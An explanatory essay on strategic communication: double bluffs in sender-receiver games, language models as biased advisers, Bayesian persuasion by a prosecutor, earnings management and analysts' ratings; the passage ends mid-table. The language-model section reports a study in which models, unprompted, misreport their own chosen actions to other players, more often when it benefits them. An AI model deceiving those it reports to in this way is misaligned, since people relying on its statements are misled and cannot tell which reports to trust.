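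The widening pupils may mean that lying had a cost even in this experiment. If lying caused guilt or took effort, then k was slightly above 0, and even a small lying cost can make reports far more informative. Wang and colleagues think effort is the more likely explanation, because guilt alone would not make senders look at the particular payoffs that each level of reasoning requires. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, also found little need to explain honesty by conscience. In their experiment, the vast majority of truthful reports were the sender's best response, meaning the report that would earn the sender the most if the sender's beliefs about the receiver were right.

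### The double bluff

A sender who expects the listener to disbelieve them can expect to gain by telling the truth. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, studied this with 285 pairs of players in Germany. Each pair faced two options, and option A paid the receiver more while option B paid the sender more. Only the sender knew the payoffs. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. While the receivers were deciding, Sutter asked the senders which option they expected the receivers to pick.

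In one version of the game, A paid the sender €5 and the receiver €15, and B reversed these amounts. Of the senders, 59 percent lied, nearly all of them expecting the receiver to believe the lie. 32 percent told the truth but expected the receiver to choose B anyway, and 9 percent told the truth and expected the receiver to follow it. In two other versions, where the sender would get only €1 more from B than from A, 25 and 28 percent of senders told the truth and expected the receiver not to believe it.

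Sutter uses the term "sophisticated truth-tellers" for people who tell the truth because they expect to be disbelieved. Their strategy works on a listener so sure of hearing a lie that she overcorrects and does the opposite of what a true message recommends. Overcorrecting for advice on a numerical scale only hurts the adviser, but when there are two options and the two sides have opposed interests, it leads the listener to choose the option the adviser wants.

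Most of these double bluffs must have failed, because 72 percent of receivers followed the message, and 74 percent did in the version with €10 at stake. If receivers in that version followed true and false messages equally often, a lie earned the sender €12.40 on average and the truth earned €7.60. The senders who told the truth for gain expected a suspicion that most receivers did not have, which is the same mistake a professor makes by inflating a letter for an employer who takes it literally.

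Some of these senders might have told the truth on principle, even though they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. To find out, Sutter repeated the experiment with teams of two or three and videotaped the senders' discussions. Of 68 sender teams, 37 told the truth and expected the receivers to choose B, and 34 of those 37 said they would earn more because the receivers would not believe them. Receiver teams were more suspicious than individuals, but they still followed the message 59 percent of the time.

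Some teams noticed that this reasoning never ends. If the receivers expect a truthful bluff, they will follow the message, so the sender should lie, but then the receivers should do the opposite of what the message says, and so on. Every team that raised this problem sent the true message. With two options, the levels of reasoning alternate between truth and lie, so a truthful message might come from a level-0 sender or a level-2 sender. Sutter points out that a third option might remove the motive for the double bluff, because receivers who disbelieved the message would not know which of the other two options to choose.

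Sutter counts the double bluff as deception because the sender intends to mislead. By Sobel's test, a double bluff deceives only if the false message would have left the receiver closer to the truth, which was not the case for most of Sutter's receivers.

### Language models as advisers

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, sometimes advise people on behalf of companies with different interests. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the adviser's position. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1, the two payoff rules and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and asked for one short message to the receiver. They made 39,569 calls in total, including variations on the basic task.

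The models reported the true number plus their bias, rather than the true number itself or a coarse category. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they reported a true figure of 0.40 as 0.52. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Any listener who knows the bias, and knows that the models add it, can subtract it from the report to recover the true number.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much a message revealed on a scale from 0, for nothing, to 1, for the full number. With a bias of 0.01, the language models averaged 0.96, compared with 0.53 in the most informative equilibrium. With a bias of 0.12, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18. The models thus revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as in the most informative equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format. Whether the prompt told the models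 to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty had a negligible effect.

In level-k terms, the models behaved like level-1 senders. They added the bias once and did not add more to offset the discount that a sensible listener would apply. They had little occasion to, because each call was a single exchange and a model never saw a listener adjust to its bias. A level-2 sender would have anticipated the discount anyway.

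The receiver was a decoder rather than a player with its own expectations. The researchers had fitted this statistical procedure to pairs of messages and true numbers, so it already applied the right discount when it was scored. A person meeting the adviser for the first time might do worse. With a bias of 0.12, a listener who took the report literally would end up 0.12 too high, and one who expected a level-2 sender would subtract 0.24 and end up 0.12 too low.

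Vagueness would not have helped the models against this decoder, which removes any constant exaggeration. The adviser loses only the square of his bias, which is 0.014 when b is 0.12, compared with 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. The result therefore does not show what the same models would do if vagueness reduced the adviser's loss.

The researchers also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. With this hint, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could often produce the theoretical answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, while the other four models almost never did. The models' own losses rose with the hint in 29 of 32 comparisons.

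The reasoning models may not have worked out the answer themselves, since the formula for the intervals is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium can have, GPT-5.5 mostly complied and named a true equilibrium interval in at most 2 percent of its messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and gave the correct intervals in 9 to 35 percent of cases.

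The decoder at first misread some of these messages. It took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 on a scale that ends at 1. It therefore scored GPT-5.5 as giving only two coarse categories when the model was using seven exact intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error by checking the text of the messages, and corrected the decoder. Even a listener fitted to an adviser's past messages can misjudge him when he changes how he words them.

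A listener cannot always correct for a language model's misreporting this easily. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models choose one of two actions and then write a message to another player about their choice, without any instruction to deceive. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions. Misreporting was generally more common when it could benefit the model, as in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss, than when the other player had already moved and the message could not affect the outcome. Models that scored better on reasoning tests tended to misreport more. A listener who knows that a report is 0.12 too high can recover the true number exactly, but one who knows only that a model sometimes names the wrong action cannot tell which messages to reverse.

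## A prosecutor bound to a procedure announced in advance

The advisers discussed so far learned the facts first and then chose what to say. A source that commits to a procedure its audience can see may design that procedure to favour itself, but it cannot change the result. An audience that discounts such a source can get better evidence by doing so, whereas an adviser would only have responded by exaggerating more.

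### The investigation that convicts most often

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit. She minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and he must report whatever he finds.

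An investigation that always found the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get 60 with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts. She knows that the other 40 are innocent.

The judge is not fooled, because she knows how often the investigation incriminates the innocent. Her belief is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in 40, which averages to the 0.3 she started with, and this is all Bayes' rule requires. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by raising her belief to exactly 0.5 when she convicts and lowering it to 0 when she acquits. Since the average is fixed, a higher belief in either case would mean fewer convictions.

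The investigation does her no good. Without it she would have freed 30 guilty people, and with it she convicts 30 innocent ones.

### A judge who discounts the evidence

Now suppose the judge distrusts prosecutors, and her belief moves only three quarters of the way from 0.3 to what the evidence supports. The old investigation raises her belief only to 0.45, and she acquits. To raise it to 0.5, the evidence must support a belief of 0.3 + 0.2/0.75, or about 0.57. The prosecutor can produce such evidence only by incriminating fewer innocent people, 23 instead of 30, so his conviction rate falls to about 53 percent. The other rows below come from the same formula, which *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) uses for audiences of this kind.

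| Weight the judge gives the evidence | Belief the evidence must support | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 13 |
| 0.29 (two sevenths) | 1.00 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | out of reach | 0 | 30 |

This judge overcorrects. She knows the prosecutor's false-alarm rate, so Bayes' rule already accounts for his bias, and her further discount corrects for nothing. She still makes fewer mistakes, whereas the listener who overcorrected for the adviser's exaggeration ended up further from the truth. Her gain grows with the discount until she convicts only on conclusive evidence. If she discounts slightly more than that, she never convicts, and 30 guilty people go free.

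*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that a buyer can gain in the same way. Suppose a product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and her alternative is worth 0.6. The seller's best policy is to reveal only whether the value is above some cutoff. If she updates correctly, the cutoff is 0.2, she buys far too often, and she ends up with 0.6 on average, the same as if she had ignored the seller. If she discounts the evidence by two thirds, the seller has to raise the cutoff to 0.6, which is the cutoff she would choose herself, and her average rises to 0.68. If she discounts it by four fifths or more, nothing will persuade her to buy.

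A source that always wants the same action prefers an audience that discounts its evidence less, but a source whose preferred action depends on the facts may benefit from more discounting. De Clippel and Zhang describe an employee, Abe, who reports on a new venture that he would like to run if it is sound. If his manager becomes too confident in the venture, she will give it to Bob instead. When she discounts Abe's evidence by a tenth, he can tell her more without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

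### Why the procedure has to come first

The adviser responded to a larger discount by reporting a larger number. The prosecutor cannot exaggerate in this way, because how strongly an "incriminating" result points to guilt depends only on the investigation's error rates. He can persuade a sceptical judge further only by reducing false alarms, and he loses a conviction for each one he removes.

If he could report "incriminating" whatever he found, the judge would ignore him and acquit all 100 defendants. Commitment therefore gains him 60 convictions, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a source a larger gain.

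The prosecutor also doesn't have to commit to reporting every result. "Bayesian Persuasion" shows that the outcome is the same if he can withhold results but not falsify them, provided the judge knows which investigation he ran. This fails if he can run tests in secret. He could then run ten tests and mention only the one that incriminates, so he would again be choosing what to say after seeing the results.

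Commitment can also be partial. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report follows official procedure with some probability and otherwise carries whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the firm reading it can't tell which. If one in five of the prosecutor's reports is "incriminating" regardless of the result, he can still convict 60 defendants in 100, but only with a stricter investigation, which incriminates two in seven of the innocent instead of three. This keeps the total share of innocent defendants incriminated, including by the reports that ignore the result, at three in seven. Once more than three reports in seven ignore the result, even a flawless investigation cannot raise the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, and convictions drop from 60 to none.

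### When a discount protects the audience

Papers on this subject define the discount parameter differently. Pan and colleagues use α for the weight on the evidence, so the judge who moves three quarters of the way has an α of 0.75. In Azrieli and Das's *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2026), α is the weight on the prior, so the same judge has an α of 0.25. De Clippel and Zhang's χ is the weight on a reference belief, which may or may not be the prior.

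Pan and colleagues prove that if an audience always moves its belief a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to what the evidence supports, persuasion cannot leave it worse off than no persuasion. The judge prefers acquittal at her prior of 0.3. Her discounted belief lies between 0.3 and what the evidence supports, so if she prefers conviction at that belief, she would prefer it even more strongly without the discount. The only mistake her discount can cause is acquitting when she should convict.

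The guarantee is modest. It compares the judge only with a judge who hears nothing, and a judge who discounts too heavily can gain nothing even from a perfect investigation. It also requires the judge's beliefs to be pulled towards the prior. Suppose instead that she puts a weight of one quarter on certain guilt and three quarters on the evidence. She then convicts when the evidence supports a belief in guilt of only one third. The prosecutor can get 90 defendants in 100 convicted, of whom 60 are innocent, and the judge would have made half as many mistakes with no investigation. The published version of the earlier paper, de Clippel and Zhang (2022), also examines when persuasion harms the audience.

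The proof also does not cover evidence that arrives in stages. A source gains nothing by spreading out its evidence when the audience updates correctly, but Azrieli and Das show that it can gain when the audience discounts. In their version of the courtroom, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25 and the judge moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior, so the best single report convicts a third of defendants. After a report that proves innocence, however, she still believes in guilt with a probability of 0.125. If the prosecutor then orders a test with a 1 percent error rate, one false positive raises her belief to about 0.53, and she convicts. Azrieli and Das do not find the best sequence, but their argument implies that no sequence can convict more than 62.5 percent of defendants.

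Under the same updating rule, a sequence of tests can do harm. Suppose the prior is again 0.3, the judge moves only a quarter of the way to the Bayesian posterior, and a corrupt prosecutor wants to convict only the innocent. If his first test proves guilt, her belief rises to 0.475, he stops, and she acquits. If it proves innocence, her belief falls only to 0.225, and he keeps ordering tests that err once in a hundred. Two false alarms in a row take her past 0.5, and she convicts. Everyone she convicts is innocent, so she would have done better with no tests at all. The proof fails here because she starts each update from a belief that doesn't fully reflect the earlier results.

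*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that a source gains no advantage from spreading evidence out when its audience's updating is "divisible," meaning that the final belief does not depend on how the evidence is grouped. Double-counting is more dangerous than discounting. Azrieli and Das point to earlier work by Levy and colleagues, in which a source can produce almost any belief it likes by sending many related reports to an audience that treats them as independent.

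### When the prosecutor misjudges the discount

A prosecutor loses more convictions by underestimating the judge's discount than by overestimating it. Suppose the judge moves only three quarters of the way to the belief that the evidence supports. If he thinks that she updates correctly, he gathers evidence that supports a 0.5 probability of guilt, she stops at 0.45, and he gets no convictions instead of 53. If he assumes that she moves only 60 percent of the way, he gathers evidence that supports 0.63 and still gets 47 convictions.

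An uncertain prosecutor should therefore gather stronger evidence than he thinks he needs. De Clippel and Zhang find that if he fears the judge's belief may be off by some margin, he should aim above her threshold by that margin. Robertson similarly finds that a prosecutor cannot persuade a loss-averse judge if he underestimates her aversion. In Kosterina's *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022), a source that does not know the audience's prior prepares for the worst one by recommending its favoured action in more states of the world, but with a lower probability.

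The judge does not always gain from the prosecutor's ignorance of her discount. If the prosecutor underestimates it, she acquits everyone and is wrong in 30 cases instead of 23. Kosterina likewise finds that greater ignorance can hurt both sides. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the source's ignorance can hurt or help the audience. The audience can do nothing, take a mild step or take the drastic step that the source most wants. A source that wrongly expects correct updating aims for the drastic step. If the audience updates a fifth as much as it should, it does nothing and gains 0, but it would have gained 0.33 from a source that knew the discount. If it updates a third as much as it should, the evidence is stronger than the mild step requires, and the audience gains 0.30 instead of 0.25.

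A source that deals with the same audience repeatedly can learn the discount from the audience's decisions. Pan and colleagues' method starts with evidence strong enough for the most sceptical audience that could be persuaded at all. It weakens the evidence in steps until a recommendation fails, returns to the last level that worked, and continues in much smaller steps. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range of possible discounts would work less well, because about half of the tests would use evidence too weak to persuade the audience, and the source would gain nothing in those rounds.

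With the judge who moves three quarters of the way, the prosecutor first assumes a weight of 0.29. His first step, to 0.79, fails, but steps of a quarter and then a sixteenth bring him to 0.72. At that weight he convicts 52 defendants in 100, one fewer than the best he could do. Over many rounds, the total loss from not knowing the discount grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no method can do better. The midpoint method's loss grows with the single logarithm. For a million rounds, the double logarithm (in base 2) is about 4 and the single logarithm is about 20.

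All this assumes that the judge's discount stays fixed while the prosecutor tests it. If she noticed the tests, she would have a reason to acquit more often than she thought right, because a prosecutor who overestimates her scepticism brings better evidence. This would work only if she could keep acquitting at that rate.

### Which sources are bound in practice

Drug trials come closest to the model. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a company must submit a trial's design to the US regulator, and that the major medical journals consider only trials registered before the first patient enrols. A company can still choose a design that favours its drug, but departing from it invalidates the study. A public taste test or a limited trial version of a program needs no such rule, because the audience sees the result for itself.

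Real prosecutors fit the model less well than the example suggests. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that withholding material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and prosecutors have every reason to volunteer the rest. But they do not fully control what evidence appears, because an unexpected witness may come forward. The judge in the model also knows how often the whole investigation would incriminate an innocent person, whereas a real judge can at best guess.

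Kamenica and Gentzkow also list schools that adopt coarse grading policies. A policy binds the school, but the teacher still picks each grade after seeing the student's work. A cap on A's limits how many she can award but doesn't ensure that the best students get them. Their weakest example is the tobacco company that commissions outside research on smoking, because the company could still suppress the results and only the harm from doing so deters it.

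Other sources are judged on their record instead of their procedure. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a designer of prediction models who may miss this standard by a small average amount, and whose audience takes the predictions at face value. The designer does best by overstating high probabilities and understating low ones. If the judge relied on a forecaster that wanted convictions as much as the prosecutor does, and that was allowed an average error of three percentage points, it could report a 50 percent chance of guilt for 66 defendants whose true rate of guilt was 45 percent. The judge would convict all 66, six more than the prosecutor could get by honestly reporting his best investigation.

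## Company earnings reports

Investors judge a company largely by the earnings its managers report, and managers often gain when the share price rises. Like the adviser, a manager sees the facts before deciding what to report, and distorting them has some downside for him. Unlike the adviser, who has a target, the manager wants the price to be as high as possible. He can also change the facts by running the company in a way that raises this year's profit but lowers later profits.

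### Borrowing from next year's earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a manager who can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, which Stein calls borrowing. For example, he might skimp on client service, or raise prices and lose customers later. Investors can't see this because the accounts don't separate it from ordinary running costs. They would notice if he cancelled a new factory, so he is less likely to cut there. The company's natural earnings, meaning what it would report without any borrowing, have a lasting part that drifts from year to year and a passing part that is gone by the next year. Nobody, including the manager, can see the two parts separately.

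Investors value a company's shares by the future earnings they expect. If they treat half of any earnings surprise as lasting and discount the future at 10 percent a year, an extra dollar of earnings now raises their forecast for every later year by 50 cents, which is worth $5 today.

Suppose the manager starts the year with all the shares and will sell 5 percent of them. Borrowing a dollar brings him a dollar in dividends and another 25 cents from the shares he sells. He bears only 95 percent of the repayment, through the shares he keeps. He therefore borrows until repaying the last dollar costs the company $1.45 next year. A manager who sold nothing would stop at $1.10, where the interest equals the 10 percent discount rate.

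Suppose a manager raises reported earnings by borrowing $10 million a year from the following year's earnings, in a company with natural earnings of $100 million. Each borrowed dollar costs between $1.10 and $1.45, so the company gives up about $12.7 million the following year. Every year it reports $97.3 million, which is its natural earnings plus the new borrowing minus the repayment. Investors know the manager's incentives, so they subtract the $10 million, add back the $12.7 million and correctly arrive at $100 million. The company still loses $2.7 million a year from the borrowing.

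If the manager stops borrowing, the company still has to repay last year's $12.7 million, and it reports $87.3 million. Investors assume that this figure includes the usual $10 million of borrowing and conclude that natural earnings have fallen to $90 million. They treat half the fall as lasting, so the company's market value drops from $973 million to $923 million. If he continued not to borrow and nothing else changed, the value would pass its old level in the third year and approach $1 billion. But he has to sell some of his shares this year, while the price is low.

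This is the same honesty trap the adviser faces, except that companies also give up good investments. Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers did not borrow from future earnings and investors did not expect them to, but a manager whose investors trusted him completely would gain by borrowing.

Economists call this signal jamming. Stein's model resembles Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of careers, in which employers infer a manager's ability from results, so he works harder to look more able. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so a manager who made less effort would look less able than he is. In Spence's account of education, wasteful schooling at least shows employers which students are stronger. Stein's managers know no more than investors about the lasting part of earnings, so their borrowing from future earnings reveals nothing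 about it.

Some economists thought that managers who cannot fool the market would not try. Michael Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and concluded that concern for the share price does not make managers invest too little. Stein answers that prices would rise in his model too, because if managers accept only projects that return 45 percent when 10 percent would be enough, news that they have accepted one is especially good.

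Managers of start-ups are less tempted to raise current earnings by reducing later ones, because a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its later ones. Stein also describes the semiconductor maker Analog Devices, which invested in young technology companies whose losses did not appear in its own accounts. In 1985, a change in accounting standards required Analog Devices to include those losses. Its investment in these companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. This fits the model, but figures from one company cannot rule out other causes, such as a shortage of good start-ups.

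### Subtracting a constant or giving less weight

A manager can also leave the business alone and change only the report. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, sets out the simplest case. The manager values each unit of share price at x, his incentive. The price rises by w, the response weight, for each unit he adds to reported earnings. Inflating the report by b units costs him ½cb², so one more unit costs him cb and gains him xw. He stops where the two are equal, at

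b = xw / c.

With an incentive of 2, a weight of 1 and a cost of 1, he inflates by 2.

This formula does not include the amount investors subtract. If they subtract 2, the price is right. If they subtract 5, the price is 3 too low, but the manager still inflates by 2, because another unit would raise the price by the same amount as before and cost him the same. The escalation therefore ends after one step, and this kind of overcorrection does not lead him to inflate more. The adviser, by contrast, had a target, so he added back part of any extra discount.

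The manager inflates his report less when investors give it less weight. If they halve the weight, he inflates by 1 instead of 2. An adviser with a target may respond to a lower weight by exaggerating more, as he did when noise made the listener cautious.

Giving reported earnings less weight also makes investors respond less to genuine news. Someone designing a score may accept this loss to discourage manipulation, but competing investors cannot. If the price rose too little on good earnings, some of them would buy until it had risen enough.

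### When investors do not know the motive

Investors can correct accurately for the bias in an earnings report only if they know the manager's incentive. A manager with a bonus to earn may badly want a high share price, while one who is about to receive stock options may want a low one, because the options will then be cheaper to exercise. In 2000 the accounting researchers Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens when investors don't know the incentive, and Nguyen (2015) summarises their results in *Reporting Bias*.

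Suppose true earnings have a variance of 1 and the cost of inflation, c, is 1. Incentives average 2 with a variance of 4, so about one manager in six wants a lower price. If investors knew each manager's incentive, they would subtract his inflation exactly and give the rest of the report full weight. Because they don't, they can subtract only the average inflation. They must also give the report less weight, because they can't distinguish differences in inflation between managers from differences in earnings.

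The right weight is the share of the variation in reports that comes from true earnings. A manager inflates by w times his incentive, so inflation has a variance of 4w², and

w = 1 / (1 + 4w²).

The solution is w = 0.5. Inflation then has a mean of 1, which investors subtract, and a variance of 1, the same as that of true earnings. A report therefore removes half of investors' original uncertainty. If they knew the incentives, it would remove all of it.

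| Manager's incentive | Inflation | Share price if true earnings are average |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 too low |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 too low |
| 2 | 1 | correct |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 too high |
| 6 | 3 | 1 too high |

Investors correct for inflated earnings reports accurately on average, but they overcorrect when a manager has a weak incentive to inflate and undercorrect when he has a strong one. They also underestimate good results. If true earnings are 2 above average and the manager has an average incentive, investors subtract the right amount for inflation but still estimate earnings at only 1 above average.

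Managers whose incentives lie between 0 and 4 would on average be better off if nobody could inflate earnings, because investors subtract most or all of what these managers add, and the managers still bear the cost of inflating. A manager with an incentive above 4 gains from inflating earnings, because investors subtract only as much as an average manager adds.

Investors who learn the weight from experience may find it hard to settle on 0.5. If they start with a weight of 1, managers inflate so much that only a fifth of the variation in reports reflects actual earnings, so investors lower the weight to 0.2 the next year. Managers then have little reason to inflate, so the reports become fairly reliable and investors raise the weight to 0.86, which brings the inflation back. These swings gradually shrink, but if managers' incentives have a variance of 6.25 instead of 4, the weight ends up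 alternating between 0.8 and 0.2, and investors who always react to last year's reports trust the figures most in the years when they are least reliable.

Revealing managers' incentives would end the swings, but managers would also inflate earnings more. In the example, the weight would rise to 1 and the average manager would inflate by 2 instead of 1. Investors would still be better off, because they could subtract each manager's inflation exactly.

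### When companies had to explain executives' pay

In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to explain in detail how they paid their executives, including the performance targets and the payouts for meeting them. *Uncertainty in Managers’ Reporting Objectives and Investors’ Response to Earnings Reports* (Ferri, Zheng and Zou, 2017) used this change to test Fischer and Verrecchia's prediction that investors respond more to earnings when they know more about managers' incentives.

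The rules applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006, so companies whose years end in December had to comply first, and those whose years end between September and November had to comply last. Ferri and colleagues compared how strongly the two groups' share prices reacted to unexpected quarterly earnings before and after the December companies complied. Their data covered 14,509 company-quarters.

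Before the rules, an unexpected dollar of earnings moved the share price by about $4.57. Afterwards, the response at the December companies rose by about 93 cents, or 20 percent, relative to the others. Ferri and colleagues found no such difference when they repeated the test for the year before. The increase was larger among companies disclosing their finance chief's pay for the first time, and among those whose new disclosures the SEC had not criticised. Loss-making companies showed no difference, perhaps because they rely less on formulas to set pay.

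The result supports the theory, though only 12 percent of the observations came from the comparison group. Closer scrutiny of pay might also have raised the response weight by discouraging managers from inflating earnings. Ferri and colleagues considered such alternative explanations and concluded that they either did not apply or would have lowered the response.

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would reduce disclosures about executive pay by simplifying the required explanation and focusing it on the chief executive and finance chief. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the existing rules remain in force while the SEC takes comments. If investors know less about managers' incentives, share prices should respond less to earnings. The effect may be small, because the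 chief executive and finance chief probably have the most influence over the accounts.

### How much of reported earnings is noise

Researchers cannot observe true earnings, so they estimate the noise by fitting a model of managers and investors to reported figures and share prices. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2019) fits such a model to annual US data from 1990 to 2016. In the model, distortions in reported earnings reverse in later years while real changes in earnings partly last, which helps to separate the two.

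Beyer and colleagues estimate that the noise in reported earnings has a variance equal to 45 percent of the variance of the yearly shocks to true earnings. When a company reports an extra dollar, investors raise their estimate of its true earnings by only 60 cents. The noise matters much less for the value of the company, because shocks to true earnings affect many years' earnings. Once Beyer and colleagues allow for this, the figure falls to about 5 percent. Some of the noise comes from accounting rules rather than managers' incentives.

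In *How uncertain is the market about managers’ reporting objectives?*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues estimated investors' uncertainty about incentives more directly, adding data on restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. They call the uncertainty small, at 0.5 to 1.9 percent of a company's assets depending on the method, and estimate that companies inflate earnings on average by no more than about a quarter of a percent of assets. But unexpected earnings are also small compared with assets, so investors lose a lot of information, equivalent to between half and one standard deviation of the unexpected part of true earnings. Bertomeu and colleagues regard their estimates of noise as similar in size to those of Beyer and colleagues.

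Luneva (2022), in *What does the market know?*, uses data on 7,410 US companies from 1992 to 2020 to estimate how much investors know before a report comes out. She estimates that they already have 76.5 percent of the information in the report about the company's earnings, but only 36.8 percent of the information about the manager's incentives. The 2006 pay rules increased what investors knew about incentives by 13 percent.

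Luneva's estimates also support the prediction that managers inflate earnings more when investors understand their incentives better. If investors knew 1 percent more about those incentives, reported earnings would become 0.16 percent less accurate, because share prices would respond more strongly to them, but the prices themselves would become 0.07 percent more accurate. If investors knew 1 percent more about the company's earnings from other sources, reports would become 0.89 percent more accurate and prices 1.25 percent more accurate, because investors would rely less on the report and managers would gain less by inflating it.

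### Cuts that may carry real news

Executives have said in surveys that they would cut research spending to meet an earnings target. In Stein's model, investors learn nothing from such cuts. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu argue in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2022, revised June 2026) that cuts can be informative when the manager knows something that investors don't. Suppose a company's share price falls and only the manager knows whether the trouble is temporary. If it is, the company can cut research for a quarter without much harm and report good earnings. A company in lasting trouble has lower earnings to begin with, and the same cut would harm it more. Investors can therefore take good earnings as a sign that the trouble will pass, even though they know the company may have cut research to achieve them.

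Aghamolla and colleagues tested this with a scandal that began in September 2003, when US regulators began investigating mutual funds for illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had no part in the scandal, which pushed down their share prices. The researchers treated a company's exposure to these funds as a sign that any fall in its share price was probably temporary.

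Companies with above-median exposure were 25 percentage points more likely than others to meet analysts' forecasts, or beat them by up to one cent, while cutting research spending. The average rate across the sample was 11 percent. After adjustment for the size of the earnings surprise, exposed companies that did this saw their shares gain about 0.9 percent more around the announcement. They also outperformed similar companies that had missed their forecasts over at least the next two years, and later restored their research spending relative to those companies. Exposed companies that beat forecasts by more than three cents showed no sign of having cut research to do so, perhaps because their results were already convincing enough.

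The effect on behaviour is surprisingly large, since the funds under investigation held on average only about 0.1 percent of a company's shares over the six years studied, counting the years before the scandal as zero. The long-run comparison is also weaker evidence than the reaction to the announcements, because a company that meets its forecast may, for reasons unrelated to research spending, be doing better than one that misses. Matching the companies on size, profitability and the fall in price cannot fully remove that difference.

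If Aghamolla and colleagues are right, investors who treat every such cut as jamming will overcorrect for companies whose trouble is temporary. The cuts are still wasteful, because these companies would have funded the worthwhile research if investors had known what their managers knew.

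## Stock analysts' recommendations

In the earnings models, all investors correct for a manager's bias in the same way, but real investors differ. An analyst at a brokerage firm studies a group of companies and publishes a rating for each, traditionally on a five-step scale: strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell. Professional fund managers and individual investors see the same rating and often act on it differently.

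### Why most ratings are favourable

Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, counted 12,924 ratings on the large US companies in the S&P 500 index in early September and grouped them into buys (59.2 percent), holds (35.9 percent) and sells (4.9 percent). Buys are unusually common now. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, gives a five-year average of 55.8 percent, and May's 59.5 percent was the highest month-end share since at least 2010.

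*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) explains why analysts' ratings are biased upward. Brokerage firms earn commissions when clients trade. Any client can act on a buy rating, but a sell rating matters mainly to clients who already own the shares, because short selling is difficult. Company managers complain about low ratings and may stop talking to analysts who give them. Clients who hold the shares also press for good ratings.

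Some analysts have a further motive because their firm belongs to an investment bank that sells new shares or bonds for the companies they rate. Banks want that business, and companies expect favourable ratings in return. Malmendier and Shanthikumar call these analysts affiliated. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), unaffiliated analysts' ratings averaged 3.76 between 1993 and 2002, and affiliated analysts' ratings were about 0.25 higher. Affiliated analysts also kept favourable ratings in place about 70 days longer. The gap in ratings was almost the same among companies that had recently issued shares or bonds, so the quality of the banks' clients does not explain it.

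Part of analysts' general lean toward favorable recommendations may be sincere. Except for the largest companies, analysts can usually choose which companies to cover, and they probably choose those they like.

### How large and small traders read a rating

Malmendier and Shanthikumar combined analysts' ratings with records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and trades over $50,000 to institutions, and left out those in between. They compared each trade's price with the latest quotes to tell whether the buyer or the seller was more eager, since an eager buyer pays close to the asking price and an eager seller accepts close to the bid. They then checked whether eager buying was unusually high or low for that company and year on the day of a rating and the next trading day.

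Their main tests covered 2,229 companies from February 1994 to July 2001, before the scandals over analysts' conflicts of interest had their full effect. Traders reacted to unaffiliated analysts' recommendations as follows.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No significant reaction |
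| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

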